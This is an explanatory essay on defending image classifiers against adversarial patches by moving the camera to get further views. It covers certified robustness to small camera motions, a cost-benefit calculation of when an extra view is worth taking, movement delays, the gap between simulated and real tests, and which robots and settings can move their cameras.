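Hu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated room with 20 household objects and the camera 2.8 metres away. They counted an image only if the smoothed classifier named the object correctly and was guaranteed to do so for every camera movement of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object. This certified accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 86.7% for the smoothed ResNet-50 when the camera did not move. Each guarantee is based on 1,000 random camera movements and holds with 99% confidence.

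The method covers only small movements. The researchers tested sideways shifts of up to 5 cm, which change the viewing direction by only about 1° at 2.8 metres. That is enough for a camera that shakes or stops slightly out of place, but far less than the change from walking round a mug. The method also needs a dense 3D map of the room to produce the images from the random positions.

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that a probabilistic certificate can be false, which is a problem in safety-critical uses, and proposes a deterministic check. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reduces computation by adding the randomness to the pixels, so fewer camera positions need to be rendered.

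Deterministic proofs have been hard to scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a task based on the same simulated room, with images of only 32 by 56 pixels and example ranges of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025°. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) still calls robustness to camera motion an open problem. Its method relies on homographies, which relate two views of a flat surface, and the researchers apply it to a classifier that recognises runways. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this work from a classifier's answers to a robot's actions.

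ViewRS, the certification method that Ruan and colleagues published with VIAT, covers wider movements on rendered objects. VIAT raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 41% to 77% and the average radius from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to up to 18° of rotation about one axis and 3° or 7° about the others.

None of these certificates protects against a patch, because they cover camera movements in a fixed scene and an attacker changes the scene. If the classifier labels a patched mug "lampshade" from every camera position within 10 cm of the current one, the smoothed classifier can return "lampshade" with a valid certificate. In an experiment, researchers know the true labels and can exclude such cases, but a robot in use has evidence only that its answer is stable. The certificate also implies that moving the camera less than 10 cm is pointless, because the answer could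 not change.

A separate line of research seeks guarantees against patches. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports improved certified robustness to patches, with accuracy on unattacked images close to that of standard models. Its classifiers take two to five times as long to run as an ordinary ResNet, but a ResNet takes only a few milliseconds, so running them is still much faster than moving most cameras to a new viewpoint.

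### What a view is worth

Suppose an error costs 100 units, and a second view cuts the error rate from 10% to 4%. The expected cost of errors falls from 10 units to 4, so the view is worth taking only if it costs less than 6. In general, a system should move when

$$(e_{\text{now}}-e_{\text{next}})\,C>c$$

where the *e* terms are the error rates without and with the extra view, *C* is the cost of an error and *c* is the cost of the view.

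The average can hide large differences between objects. In this invented breakdown, the overall error rates are still 10% and 4%.

| Classifier after the first image | Share of objects | Error, one view | Error, two views | Value of second view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 20% | 30% | 8% | 22 units |
| Confident | 80% | 5% | 3% | 2 units |

If moving the camera for another view carries a penalty of 5 units, the average total penalty per object is 10 units when the camera never moves, 9 when it always moves, and 6.6 when it moves only if the classifier is unsure. Moving only when the classifier is unsure gives the lowest total because those objects, about a fifth of them all, account for most of the benefit of moving.

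But a patch that produces a confident wrong answer would then keep the camera still. Suppose a second view would correct half of those errors, and so is worth 50 units on a patched object. Checking every confident answer is then worthwhile only if more than about one in 16 comes from a patched object. If the loss from an error is 1,000 units, the value of each second view rises tenfold, and checking every object is worthwhile even when there are no attackers. The case for a compulsory second view is therefore strongest where mistakes are very serious, such as at a secure door.

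Better training makes moving the camera less valuable. If a method like VIAT reduced the two error rates to 6% and 3%, the second view would be worth 3 units instead of 6.

### Delay, energy and obstacles

Choosing a view takes little computing time. Yang and colleagues measured 11.5 milliseconds for REIN-EAD on a face, of which the policy took about 0.18 milliseconds (1.6%) and the perception network took the rest. The total appears to cover one view, since the image network alone takes 8.13 milliseconds, about as long as a defence that processes a single image. At that rate, sixteen views would need about 0.18 seconds.

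That total excludes the time spent moving the camera. If a robot arm needs half a second to reach each new position and stop shaking, 15 moves take 7.5 seconds, about 40 times as long as the computing. Stopping after four views would save six seconds, while making the policy faster would save almost no time.

Some systems already charge for movement when they score a view. INSPECT, a system that chooses where a robot should look to check an assembled machine, comes from Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *INSPECT*. It subtracts a penalty proportional to

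$$d=\frac{|\Delta\text{yaw}|}{45^\circ}+\frac{|\Delta\text{pitch}|}{30^\circ}$$

from the evidence it expects a view to provide. Moving 45° round the object therefore costs as much as moving 30° up or down. The formula counts angles only, so an engineer would have to add a drone's battery use or an arm's risk of knocking over a glass.

The measured benefit was modest. On images of real gearboxes, people could fully verify the assembly in 41.7% of cases with the chosen view, up from 34.8% with the original. In recordings of angle grinders, correct decisions rose from 50.6% to 54.3%. The grinder test used the same perception model in both conditions, so the gain came from the choice of view. If every decision that is not correct carries a loss of 100 units, choosing the view saves an average of 3.7 units per decision, which would not justify a slow or risky movement.

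Wen and colleagues also had to separate two ways that evidence comes into view in their training videos. Sometimes the worker moved their head, which a robot's camera can imitate, and sometimes the worker turned the part over, which a camera cannot do. Likewise, a robot that needs to see the underside of a mug has to pick the mug up.

### From simulation to a real camera

REIN-EAD's simulated camera has none of these difficulties. Yang and colleagues calculate its next position by adding the chosen rotation to its current yaw and pitch. The camera reaches that position instantly and exactly, stays at the same distance, and never meets an obstacle. They use this model of movement in all their environments, including CARLA, a realistic driving simulator where they tested detection of patched vehicles.

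The images are also approximations. For the face tests, a generative model reconstructed each head in 3D from a single photograph. A face recognition network gave the rendered views an average similarity of 0.58 to the original photographs, where 1 is a perfect match. Real photographs of one person from different angles would not reach 1 either, but some of the difference probably comes from the reconstruction. The object tests used scans reduced from millions of surface triangles to 10,000 each.

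It is hard to predict whether real conditions would favour the defender or the attacker. Poor printing and changing light may weaken a patch, while motion blur and errors in the camera's position may make the views harder to combine. The tests of the printed turtle and the altered road signs used real cameras, but the views were not chosen to resist the attack. EAD and REIN-EAD choose views to resist attacks, but their tests used simulated cameras. A combined test would place a printed patch in front of a real camera controlled by a trained defensive policy.

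Researchers can train real robots to look for missing information. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained robots on eight tasks, five of them with real hardware. In one, an arm with a camera on its wrist searched a cluttered shelf for an object. During training, a separate part of the program used extra information, such as an object detector's output, to estimate which movements were helpful. The policy received only the information the robot would have in use. It outperformed policies trained to imitate successful demonstrations and policies trained the same way but without the extra information.

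The researchers trained on real robots partly because cameras, depth sensors and touch sensors are hard to simulate well enough. They also point out that many informative viewpoints are hard to reach in clutter. Training in simulation can still transfer to real robots. Sakamoto and colleagues' model, trained on rendered scenes, outperformed the untrained version on a real arm. Neither study included anyone trying to fool the robot, so both are evidence that such policies can be trained, but not that the policies resist patches.

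### Where movement is possible

Moving the camera is most promising for inspection arms, because the object stays still, the surroundings are known and a few seconds' delay may be acceptable. Household and warehouse robots can also take another look before they grasp something, and an underwater vehicle or a drone can circle a target if it has enough battery.

A car cannot leave its lane to see a road sign from the side, but its designers can add cameras or train the classifier on more viewpoints. A security camera that only pans and tilts has a similar limit, because it stays on the same side of the object when it turns.

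A face recognition system at an entrance could use several fixed cameras or ask the visitor to turn their head. Asking the visitor to turn requires no extra cameras, but it lets an attacker wearing glasses with an adversarial patch control the viewpoint, for instance by turning less than instructed. A website that classifies an uploaded photograph has no camera to move. It can request another picture, but the attacker will choose that one too.
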